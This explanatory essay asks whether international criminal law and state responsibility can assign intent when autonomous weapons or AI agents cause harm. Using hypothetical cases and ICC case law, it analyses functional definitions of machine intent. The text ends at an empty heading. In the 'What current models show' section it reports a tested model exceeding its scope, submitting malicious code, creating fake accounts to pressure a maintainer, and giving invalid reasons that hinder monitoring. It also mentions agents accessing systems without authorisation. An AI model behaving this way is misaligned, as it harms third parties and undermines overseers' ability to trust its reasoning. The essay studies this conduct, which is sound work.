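# Can international law assign intent when an autonomous AI system causes harm?

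## The legal question and three cases to test it

International law binds states in their dealings with one another and, for a small number of grave crimes, also binds individual people. Many of its prohibitions depend on what someone meant or knew. Deliberately firing on civilians is a war crime, for example, but killing a civilian by honest mistake usually is not. These rules developed around weapons that a person aimed, so a court could look for intent in that person.

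AI systems complicate the search for intent. An autonomous weapon system, which can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, may strike something that nobody told it to strike. An AI agent, which pursues a task through many steps and chooses its own actions with software tools, may enter a computer that nobody told it to enter. In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani describes the difficulty as a non-human agent that now stands between human intent and the use of force. A programmer or commander may well have helped to cause the attack, but criminal responsibility requires more than a causal contribution, and the missing element is usually the state of mind.

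In military usage, an unintended engagement is a use of force by a system that its developers and users did not intend. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, extends the term to other unintended activities of military AI and describes their technical causes. Training on biased, incomplete or poor data can leave a system brittle, which means that it works only within a narrow set of assumptions. It then behaves unexpectedly when its surroundings differ from those it was trained on, as when a target recogniser trained on desert images is flown over a snowbound city. Engineers call this change distributional shift. More thorough training is only a partial remedy, because a system that keeps learning in the field can develop emergent behaviour, which nobody designed. For many of these systems, developers also cannot fully explain how an input leads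 to an output, so they struggle to predict the output in a new place.

An adversary can also cause harm by feeding a system false data (data poisoning), jamming it until it malfunctions, or tricking it into misidentifying an object (an evasion attack). Buchan imagines an attacker who works out how a system recognises military objects and then puts stickers on a civilian object, so that the system mistakes it for a military installation and attacks it. The attacker in that example intends the harm, but the state that launched the weapon does not.

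### Two systems of responsibility

International law deals with the aftermath of such an event in two separate ways, and they do not ask for the same proof.

Individual criminal responsibility falls on people. To convict someone, the prosecutor has to prove both an act and a mental element, or mens rea, which is the state of mind that the crime requires. The best-known international court that tries individuals today is the International Criminal Court (ICC), which works under a treaty called the Rome Statute and hears cases of war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. Its predecessor at Nuremberg explained the focus on individuals: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities." *Mind the Gap* (2015), a study by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, quotes this line.

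State responsibility falls on the state as a whole. The state must stop the wrongful conduct and make reparation, but no one faces a prison sentence under these rules. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (the ILC Articles). The Articles require attribution, the legal step that treats conduct as the state's own, and a breach of an obligation that the state owed. They do not list a guilty mind as a requirement.

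McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, infers that autonomous weapons raise no special problem for state responsibility, since a state can commit a wrongful act without any evidence of intent. That inference is a little too quick, because the ILC Articles contain secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible for a breach and what follows. Primary rules determine what the state must or must not do, and they can include a mental requirement. Buchan separates objective responsibility, which needs no fault, from subjective responsibility, which needs intent or negligence, and quotes the Commission's commentary that the Articles "lay down no general rule" on the choice between them. Most writers on the ban on force between states read intent into it. Buchan thinks they are wrong, but the disagreement is enough to show that intent can matter for states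 too.

The two systems can lead to different results for the same event. A state may owe compensation for a bombing even if no soldier could be convicted for it. Human Rights Watch's complaint is about individual responsibility, and it concedes that responsibility for an autonomous weapon's unlawful acts could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state that used it.

International law places duties mainly on states, on individuals for international crimes, and to some extent on organisations such as the United Nations. It currently places none on machines. International criminal tribunals generally have jurisdiction only over natural persons, meaning human beings, which excludes both robots and companies. Human Rights Watch adds that a robot lacks the intentionality that a crime requires and could not experience punishment as punishment. McDougall records that the states discussing autonomous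 weapons in Geneva agreed in 2018 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about non-military AI agents, partly for the practical reason that it would be hard to give an agent a traceable identity, let alone an intent or a legal personality.

### Degrees of fault

"Intent" covers several states of mind, which lawyers rank on a scale together with lesser forms of fault. The table illustrates this scale with a roofer stripping tiles from a house beside a pavement. In every row a tile injures a passer-by, and only the roofer's state of mind changes.

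| Degree of fault | Meaning | The roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Acting in order to bring about a result | Throws a tile at a neighbour to injure him |
| Oblique intent | Acting while aware that a result is virtually certain to follow, without seeking it | Tips a whole load onto a packed pavement to clear the roof quickly, wishing nobody harm but knowing that someone will be hit |
| Dolus eventualis | Foreseeing that a result may follow and accepting it | Sees that people pass now and then, realises that a tile may hit one of them, and accepts that in order to finish before the rain |
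| Recklessness | Knowingly taking an unjustified risk | Sees the same people and the same risk, and throws anyway, trusting that the tiles will miss |
| Negligence | Failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take | Never thinks about the pavement, though any careful roofer would |

The roofers in the third and fourth rows would look the same to an onlooker. They differ in whether the roofer has accepted that someone may be injured or is counting on avoiding an injury. Because this difference is so hard to prove, lawyers often discuss dolus eventualis and recklessness together. Below negligence is plain accident, as when the roofer fences off the pavement and hangs a net, but a tile falls through a flaw in the net that no inspection would have found. Only strict liability, which requires no fault, would make the roofer liable then. Special intent is a further purpose that defines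 certain crimes, and it is separate from this scale. Genocide, for example, requires the aim of destroying a protected group.

Liability depends on which mental states a rule covers. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, war crimes generally require "intent and knowledge". McDougall explains that lawyers equate this with direct and oblique intent, and that the ICC has interpreted the required knowledge as "virtual certainty". Dolus eventualis, recklessness and negligence ordinarily fall short, so the last three roofers would not meet this standard.

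Civil courts set a much lower threshold. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that in negligence law a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its AI agent was unpredictable. The kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it came about, and published incidents have now made it foreseeable that agents exceed their instructions. On this argument, unpredictability counts against whoever deployed the system. In a war crimes trial it would more likely help the defence, because someone who could not predict an attack on civilians could hardly have been certain that it would happen.

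### The responsibility gap

Because a machine cannot be held responsible and the law sets a high mental threshold for holding a person responsible, it seems that in some cases harm will occur but no person will meet the conditions for responsibility. This claimed situation is called the responsibility gap.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the claim its classic form in *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the orders were clear. The machine has reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow then considers who could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and in any case, the more a system learns for itself, the less its makers can predict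 or control what it does. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a more plausible candidate, since an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold the officer responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets. And punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling.

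Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to fully control but not autonomous enough to be held responsible for what they do. Sparrow concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

This argument is about morality, and about machines with something like goals of their own. Sparrow accepts the artillery comparison for the weapons that existed in 2007, and the comparison seems to hold for any later weapon that merely makes mistakes.

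Human Rights Watch turned the claim into a legal one, and its version assumes much less about the machine, only that the weapon can attack civilians in a way that the people around it did not foresee. A person who deploys the weapon is then directly responsible only if they did so intending a crime, and the programmer may have neither intended nor foreseen one. The group also argued that a superior's liability for the crimes of subordinates would rarely apply, and it called for a ban. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) repeated the claim a decade later, this time emphasizing AI whose "black box" workings the operator cannot understand.

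Scholars still dispute whether the gap exists. McDougall reviewed the literature to find out why, and found that they were largely answering different questions. Some deny the gap exists. Others accept that it exists but are not troubled by it. A third group sees it as a problem that new criminal law could solve, and a fourth thinks it has no fair solution, so states must ban or restrict the weapons.

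Much of the disagreement comes from what each writer assumes about the weapon. In McDougall's test case, a system has passed its legal review and trials and its operators use it as intended, but it kills civilians in a way nobody predicted, before anyone has a realistic chance to stop it. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, once dismissed weapons that "go rogue" as a Hollywood invention. If so, the test case never arises. Charles Dunlap, a retired US military lawyer, argued that deploying a weapon one expects to attack unforeseeably is already a punishable breach, so someone can always be punished. McDougall replies that no testing is exhaustive and that the law does not require a perfect record. An army could therefore deploy a system lawfully, the system could still do something unforeseen, and the operator would lack the mental element of a war crime. McDougall's reply seems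 right, at least for systems that learn.

Views about blame also matter. Writers who are not troubled by an accountability gap point out that no court convicts a soldier of a war crime for killing a civilian out of exhaustion or on bad information. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has made a similar comparison between human mistakes and those of autonomous weapons, and *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes it. Some writers want new crimes of recklessness or negligence, but they face the objection that these would make scapegoats of people who did little wrong. McDougall concludes that this is a policy question, and that states can amend criminal law to close the gap if they want to, once they have decided who should carry the risk.

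### Three cases

With so much riding on assumptions, it helps to fix the facts in advance. The three cases that follow are hypothetical.

In case A, an army sends an autonomous munition against enemy radars. The munition misidentifies its target in 1 engagement in 100, and one of these errors destroys a civilian bus. McDougall lists the Harpy, an Israeli munition that loiters in the air and homes in on radar signals, among the systems already in service. The legal researcher Marta Bo uses a similar example in the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, where a weapon programmed to attack military targets such as tanks hits a bus full of civilians.

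Each engagement carries a 1 per cent risk of misidentification. Over 300 engagements, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misidentification is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, though not every misidentification would kill a civilian. The case leaves open whether the commander knew the error rate.

In case B, a state tells its defensive cyber agent to stop an intrusion, and the agent disables hospital servers in a third state that had no part in the dispute. Buchan considers such mistakes particularly likely in cyberspace, because networks are so interconnected that an operation easily spreads from one country to another, and because things happen too fast for a human supervisor to step in. Even a supervisor who has time may simply defer to the system. It is also hard to find out who carried out a cyber operation. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual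 criminal responsibility for war crimes*, warns that autonomy compounds this difficulty, because investigators who trace the operation may still find no human being with the required mental state.

In case C, an AI agent that a private company is testing breaks into a foreign government's health portal. There is no armed conflict, and no state gave an order. The case resembles real incidents of 2026. Blycha and colleagues cite one in which an AI agent accessed data in Australia's Medicare system without authorisation.

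## Whether an AI system's own goals can count as intent

In each of the three cases, a prosecutor may find no human who intended the harm, but the system was pursuing a goal. The munition was searching for radars, the cyber agent was trying to stop an intrusion, and the company's agent presumably entered the health portal because that helped with its task. If goals like these counted as intent, the system would have the missing mental element.

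Deciding whether an AI system's goals can count as intent may not require deciding whether the system is conscious. Courts cannot inspect anyone's mind, so they infer intent from what the accused did, said and knew. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes an English trial judge who told the jury that they "cannot take the top of a man's head off" and look inside. Ashton argues that intent does not need a human brain, and points to New Caledonian crows, which bend wire into hooks to reach food. On this view, intent depends on how a goal shapes behaviour.

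### A functional definition

Under the functional account, we identify the reason for an action by considering what the system would have done if a particular result were going to happen anyway. If the system would then have had no reason to act, it acted to bring about that result. If it would still have acted, the result was incidental.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate this with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. Bob would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would reach it.

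Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, put the idea into symbols. They assume that the system picks the action with the highest expected utility (EU), which is the value of the possible results weighted by how likely the system takes each to be. Let a be the action taken, a′ an alternative, O a set of outcomes, and oₐ the values that those outcomes have if the system does a. The system intends to affect the outcomes in O if, for some alternative a′,

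EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed at oₐ)

and no smaller part of O passes the same test.

In words, once O is guaranteed, some alternative is at least as good as what the system did. The second condition excludes irrelevant results. Without it, the money and the car would pass the test together, because guaranteeing the money alone makes the fire pointless. The definition uses a set because an agent can have several reasons. A bomber who wants two people dead, and would plant the bomb for either death alone, loses the motive only when both deaths are guaranteed.

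Ward and colleagues refine the definition of intent so that it applies to particular outcomes. If a surgical robot operates on a dying patient and the patient dies, the robot intended to affect whether the patient lived, but it did not intend the death.

### Means or side effect in case B

In case B, a state's defensive cyber agent disabled hospital servers in a third state while stopping an intrusion. Suppose that stopping the intrusion has a value of 10 to the agent and that taking any action subtracts 1. Its action then has a value of 9, and doing nothing has a value of 0.

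The agent may have shut down the hospital's servers because the intruder was relaying the attack through them. If those servers had been about to fail anyway, the agent could have done nothing and still got the full 10. That is more than 9, so the shutdown was the agent's means, and the agent intended it. Alternatively, the agent may have sent a command to disable the intruder's own machine, and the command spread to the hospital. In that case, a guaranteed failure at the hospital would not have stopped the intruder. Doing nothing would still be worth 0, so the shutdown was a side effect.

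Network records might show which of these happened. A harder problem, which remains even when they do, is that intent can depend on how the analyst describes the events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits and kills one man, and the collision stops it before it reaches the five. The person who diverted it intended the man's death if the analyst treats the collision and the death as a single event that stops the trolley, but intended only the collision if the analyst treats them as separate events.

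In case B, a defence lawyer could likewise separate "the servers go offline" from "the hospital loses its patient records" and argue that the agent intended only the first. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way. They suggest treating the two as a single event when the agent cannot imagine one without the other. What a cyber agent can imagine depends on what it had registered about its target, which may have been only a network address. If nothing in its processing connected the address with a hospital, it did not intend to disable a hospital, whether the events are separated or combined.

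The lawyer's argument matters less once oblique intent counts, as it does for most war crimes. The formal definitions above cover only direct intent, so Ashton adds a definition of oblique intent. Under it, a system obliquely intends a side effect if, when it acts, it estimates that the effect is almost certain to follow either from the action or from the action's success. The second condition covers actions that are unlikely to succeed. Someone who plants an unreliable bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance may doubt that it will go off, but knows that the passengers will die if it does. Likewise, if the agent in case B gave its command only a 40 per cent chance of stopping the intruder, but predicted that success would almost certainly take down the hospital, it obliquely intended that result. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021)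 builds this definition into Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework.

Whether the system had intent then depends on its forecast, and some learning systems never make an explicit one. Ashton's definition of direct intent also seems too broad, because one clause allows a court to infer an aim whenever the system had an alternative that was foreseeably less likely to cause the result. On a literal reading, the munition in case A would intend to hit the bus if its software included an estimate of its own error rate and it could have held its fire. By the same reasoning, a driver who could have stayed at home would intend every crash. Ashton recognizes this problem, noting that a very safe autonomous car might never leave the garage, but keeps the clause.

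### Attempts to measure intent

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, because it is hard to determine a real AI system's expected utilities. In this version, an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour.

They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on those levels, it ignored the coin and ran to the end as usual, so it had not been running there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route.

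Ward and colleagues also tried the method in a few conversations with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to get emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get the user to medical help.

Another conversation shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations: the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, or it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. This is a serious problem for an investigator, because changing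 the scenario can change what the test is meant to measure. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches their definition only for a system that makes the best choice under every such change, and they say it is unclear how far language models fit that description.

Other researchers have proposed numerical scores. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) introduces an "intention quotient" for analysing a system's behaviour after it has caused unintended harm. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test that rates a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being prompted), commitment over time, and coherence. The average places the system on one of five levels, and systems at higher levels would need closer human oversight. Developers could lower the score by limiting the system's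 memory, planning or access to tools.

Chiappetta and Mahari have proposed this test but have not run it on any system. Their one worked example is an imaginary contract-drafting assistant, which they score at about 3.0. The score describes how purposefully a system behaves in general, whereas a criminal court needs to know whether the accused intended a particular result. Because the test averages the scores, a system with no foresight but full marks on everything else would score 3.2 and reach the second-highest level, even though under Ashton's definition it could not have intended anything it did not foresee.

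Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, treat a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would use these to trace responsibility back to the people who built, adapted, deployed or used the system. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The request was innocent and the agents cannot be sued, so the court would examine the choices that gave the system its goals and left it without limits. Mukherjee and Chang support the idea with legal analysis of five case studies, including a self-driving car collision and algorithmic price-fixing, but none from the law of armed conflict.

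### What current models show

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed.

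The fake accounts look like a means in the functional sense. They had no evident use except to get the code accepted, so the model presumably would not have made them if the maintainer had already accepted it. It is harder to say whether the model knew it was attacking a real person.

The institute replayed the scenario in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. During the attacks, it frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

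In criminal law, knowledge means awareness at the time of the act, so a person who sincerely believes that the victim is a dummy does not know that they are attacking a human being. The model's answers to direct questions show that it could work out that real people would be harmed. They do not show that this conclusion played any part in its processing while it attacked, and its written reasoning often suggested that it played none.

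The model's invalid reasons suggest a comparison with wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat this as equivalent to knowledge. The comparison works only if the model concluded that the people were simulated because that conclusion allowed it to continue. The functional account suggests testing this by giving the model an easy way to finish the task without attacking anyone and seeing whether it still reaches the same conclusion. On the existing results, it seems fair to say that the model had the relevant information, but not yet that it was aware of it.

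Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which the excuse of ignorance is stronger. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without an internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained access to real outside systems. A human hacker misled in this way could plausibly claim an honest mistake.

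Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write out before they act. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models which give invalid justifications for their actions could be harder to monitor. An investigator who believed Mythos 5's stated reasons would conclude that it had made an honest mistake about its targets.

Ashton expected algorithms to be easier to judge than people, because an investigator can look inside them. Reading a model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for that. If the agent in case C left no written plan to break into the portal, it might still have had one, especially if its training had discouraged it from writing such plans down. A written plan would be better evidence, although the models in the AISI study also wrote down reasons that did not hold up. An investigator would therefore need the training history as well as the transcript.

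### Evidence of a goal and a finding of guilt

If investigators establish that the agent in case B took down the hospital's servers as a means to its goal, a court could use that finding of fact about the system as evidence. But guilt is a legal status, and a court can assign it only to someone the law treats as capable of committing the crime.

International criminal law does not count an AI system's own goals as intent, because its courts try only natural persons. Zanjani, in *Killer Robots, Illusionists in Forming the Future ICL*, adds that a robot could not learn from punishment.

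The rule about natural persons is a choice that states could change. Law has often attached consequences to the acts of people or entities that it did not recognise as ordinary persons. Mukherjee and Chang cite Roman law, under which a slave had no legal personality but could do business with a fund that the master provided, and creditors could sue the master up to the value of the fund. Domestic courts also convict companies of crimes, which Ashton takes as a sign that intent need not belong to a single human mind. Ashton also raises the objection that companies are made up of humans who have intentions of their own. The ICC cannot try companies either, and trying a machine would require a larger change in the law than trying a company.

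An AI system's lack of legal status also affects its owner's liability. Ashton explains that an accomplice is normally liable only if someone else commits the crime. Because what an AI system does is not legally a crime, its owner cannot be its accomplice. An owner who uses the system as a tool is guilty in the ordinary way, but only if the owner personally has the required intent.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, dispute the claim that punishing machines is pointless. A system that pursues goals needs resources such as money and computing power. If the law takes these away in response to harmful conduct, a competent system will avoid that conduct, whether or not it can suffer. Arbel and colleagues therefore reject the view of Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who would regulate AI systems as risky agents without intentions.

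Deterrence works only if the penalty falls on the right system. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult other companies' systems, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the connection. To address this, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable humans but run by AI systems, which could hold property and be sued.

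This answer is reasonable for commercial agents that have assets to lose, but much weaker for a munition that destroys itself on impact. It also does not address retribution, the part of punishment that Zanjani thinks victims are owed. The families of the people on the bus in case A would probably not accept the loss of computing time as justice.

The most practical worry is that finding a machine guilty would shield the humans behind it. A commander could blame the agent, and a developer could put it in a company with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues would keep owners liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Mukherjee and Chang avoid the problem by denying the machine any legal personality, and Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI agents as legal objects tied to identified legal persons. The last two proposals seem safer for serious crimes because they leave no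 separate defendant to take the blame.

In the Singapore civil case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), as Ashton recounts, a program had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. The exchange argued that the trades were void because one side had known of the other's mistake. The Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program, and rejected the argument. It could rely on the programmer's state of mind because the program always gave the same output for the same input. A programmer's intentions are a much less reliable guide to a system that learns its own methods.

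Evidence about such a system's goals can help either side. If the agent in case B was rewarded only for stopping intrusions, with no penalty for damage to third parties, that is a reason to look at whoever designed the reward. If the agent pursued a goal that its instructions had ruled out, that supports a commander's claim not to have intended the attack.

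## The mental element of war crimes and the person who deploys the system

Since no court can convict a machine, a war crimes prosecutor has to prove what a person meant or knew. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) noted that the policy debate had paid little attention to how, in practice, the law would hold humans responsible for violations involving autonomous weapons. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), what the prosecutor must prove depends largely on Article 30 of the Rome Statute.

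### Article 30, element by element

The Statute requires "intent and knowledge" for every crime "unless otherwise provided". This requirement covers the material elements of a crime, which are the conduct, its consequences, and the circumstances that make it criminal, such as the victim being a civilian. Article 30 has a separate test for each. The table applies these tests to case A, in which an army's munition searches for enemy radars and destroys a civilian bus by mistake.

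| Element | What the accused must have meant or known | The commander in case A |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Means to engage in it | Meant to launch the munition |
| Consequence | Means to cause it, or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events" | Did not want the bus destroyed, and at most saw a small risk of such an error |
| Circumstance | Is aware that it exists | Did not know that the target would be a civilian bus |

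The obvious charge in case A is the war crime of "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians. As Jain explains, the ICC treats this as a crime of conduct, so the attack need not have any particular result. The prosecution must prove that the accused deliberately launched an attack on a target they knew was civilian. The commander in case A did not know about the bus, so the charge fails the test in the last row of the table. For a crime that depends on a result, such as murder, the prosecution would also have to meet the test for consequences.

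Even the element in the first row can be hard to establish. In its 2019 judgment against the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, the ICC defined directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". The commander in case A decided to attack radars, but the munition selected the bus. Bo, drawing on work by the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, considers it unclear whether an attack caused by an AI system's failure is the commander's act at all. If it is not, a court would acquit without considering the mental element.

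An unpredictable weapon can make intent hard to establish even when the user wants to commit a crime. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, imagines a soldier who uses a learning weapon to kill a wounded enemy, whom the law protects. On the majority view, someone who means to cause a death has direct intent even if success is unlikely. But some commentators read "intent and knowledge" as requiring both, so the soldier must also be aware that the death will follow. On that reading, a murderer could escape conviction by choosing an unreliable weapon, which is a good reason to prefer the majority view.

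### From accepted risk to virtual certainty

The ICC once set a lower threshold for consequences. In 2007, a pre-trial chamber in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga held that dolus eventualis was enough under Article 30.

Two years later, another chamber rejected this view in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose militia had crossed from Congo into the Central African Republic. The chamber reasoned that "will occur" describes an event that is expected to be inevitable, and that together with "in the ordinary course of events" it requires "virtual certainty", meaning that the consequence will follow unless something unforeseen prevents it (International Criminal Court, 2009). It added that the drafters could have written "may occur" if they had wanted to include dolus eventualis.

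The chamber found support in the drafting history. A 1996 collection of proposals contained a separate paragraph on recklessness, with a note that negotiators should consider recklessness and dolus eventualis further. Dolus eventualis then disappeared from the drafts, and a working group in Rome later deleted the paragraph on recklessness. The wording about the ordinary course of events did not change. The chamber inferred that the drafters had left out both recklessness and dolus eventualis, the lower forms of fault.

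This mattered for Bemba because the chamber found that he lacked the mental element for committing the crimes jointly with others. It then considered his liability as a superior under Article 28.

Lubanga's own trial chamber adopted the stricter reading in 2012. So did the chamber that convicted Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes that included an attack on a civilian population. In the Katanga judgment, the International Criminal Court (2014) described the standard as close to certainty but short of it, since nobody can demonstrate absolute certainty about the future. In the English version that Jain quotes, the accused must find it "nigh on impossible" to imagine that the consequence will not occur, but neither this formula nor the others specify a numerical probability.

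### "Wilfully" in the older law

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, has a lower threshold because it makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) quotes the Red Cross commentary on this word. "Wilfully" covers someone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening", but excludes ordinary negligence. The commentary calls the covered state of mind recklessness, although the element of acceptance makes it closer to what other lawyers call dolus eventualis.

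The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this approach in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. In one incident, a shell hit the city's Markale market in February 1994. As Jain recounts, the trial chamber used expert evidence to work out where the shell had come from, and noted that there was no military target nearby. It found that the attackers had targeted civilians either intentionally or recklessly. One judge disagreed about the source of the shell, but the appeals chamber upheld the finding. The tribunal did not have to choose between intention and recklessness because either was enough, but at the ICC the choice could have decided the case.

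Coco gives an example in which the two standards lead to different results. A general knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before but, under pressure to get results, dismisses the warnings and sends it into a city. The weapon then mistakes a school for an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers. The general could be guilty of attacking civilians under the Galić standard, but knowing about earlier errors is not enough under Article 30 unless the general was almost sure that the weapon would make another.

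Some war crimes in the Rome Statute also include the word "wilfully", and Article 30's default mental element applies unless another rule provides otherwise. Ramírez García de León (2021), in *Requirement of Mens Rea for War Crimes*, thinks that the word does not lower the threshold, because states were keeping the language of the older treaties. Ramírez García de León still finds nothing in Article 30 that strictly prevents the ICC from hearing cases of reckless war crimes, but expects it to concentrate on the worst offenders. That reading of Article 30 seems optimistic given the Court's judgments since Bemba. In any case, the definition of the crime of attacking civilians has the word "intentionally", which the Katanga chamber held adds nothing to the default rule.

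Under the Galić standard, the court in case A would examine the risk and the reasons for taking it, a question it would not reach under Article 30. Every commander who fires artillery accepts some possibility of hitting civilians, so in practice that acceptance alone cannot be a crime. A 1 per cent chance of error might be justified against a radar on an empty ridge, but not against one beside a busy bus route.

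### Near-certainty over a whole campaign

So far, case A has concerned a single launch. With a 1 per cent error rate, the chance that at least one of 300 independent engagements will go wrong is about 95 per cent. The table shows how this chance changes with the length of the campaign.

| Engagements | Expected misidentifications | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39.5% |
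| 500 | 5 | 99.3% |

A commander who plans 500 engagements can therefore be nearly certain that the munition will hit at least one wrong target, but it is much less clear that the commander intends to harm any particular victim.

One argument for finding intent is that the victim's identity rarely matters in criminal law. Someone who leaves a bomb in a crowded market does not know who will die, and no court would acquit them for that reason. Greipl discusses a related case in which a soldier's weapon kills a wounded enemy other than the one the soldier had in mind. Common-law systems apply the doctrine of transferred intent to similar accidents, though Greipl warns that learning systems may make it harder to prove that the user's conduct caused the death. If the victim's identity does not matter, perhaps it also does not matter which of the 500 engagements goes wrong. Otherwise, a commander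 could avoid liability by dividing a large operation into many small orders.

The main argument on the other side is that the mental element has to accompany the act. The market bomber performs one act and is nearly certain that it will kill, while the commander makes 500 decisions, each time 99 per cent confident of hitting a radar. When the army launched the munition that destroyed the bus, the risk was 1 per cent.

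Adding up the risks would also punish armies for how much they fight, however careful they are. A munition with a tenth of the error rate, used 5,000 times, gives the same 99.3 per cent. By this reasoning, any army that fights for long enough intends to kill civilians, even if it uses the most accurate weapons available, and a government that builds motorways intends the deaths on them.

These objections seem decisive if the commander orders the engagements one at a time. They are weaker if a single order releases 500 munitions at once, because the overall result of that one act is nearly certain. Even so, the order is directed at radars, so it is hard to describe as an attack directed against civilians. A better fit is the Statute's separate crime of launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The harm from five errors in 500 attacks might not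 be clearly excessive, depending on what was hit and how much the radars mattered.

The 99.3 per cent figure also depends on generous assumptions. If only one misidentification in five hits civilians, the chance of hitting civilians at least once in 500 engagements falls to about 63 per cent. The errors may not be independent either. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a software flaw makes every munition choose the wrong target, and otherwise none of them does, the average error rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of any error in the whole campaign is also only 1 per cent. Bo adds that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances. A defence lawyer could use any of these points to argue that the commander was not virtually certain that civilians would be hit.

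A known pattern of errors would be much stronger evidence than an average error rate. Suppose incident reports show that the munition almost always mistakes buses with a certain roof antenna for radars. A commander who has read the reports and sends the munition over a depot full of these buses is virtually certain that it will strike one, even if its overall error rate is 1 per cent.

### The operator

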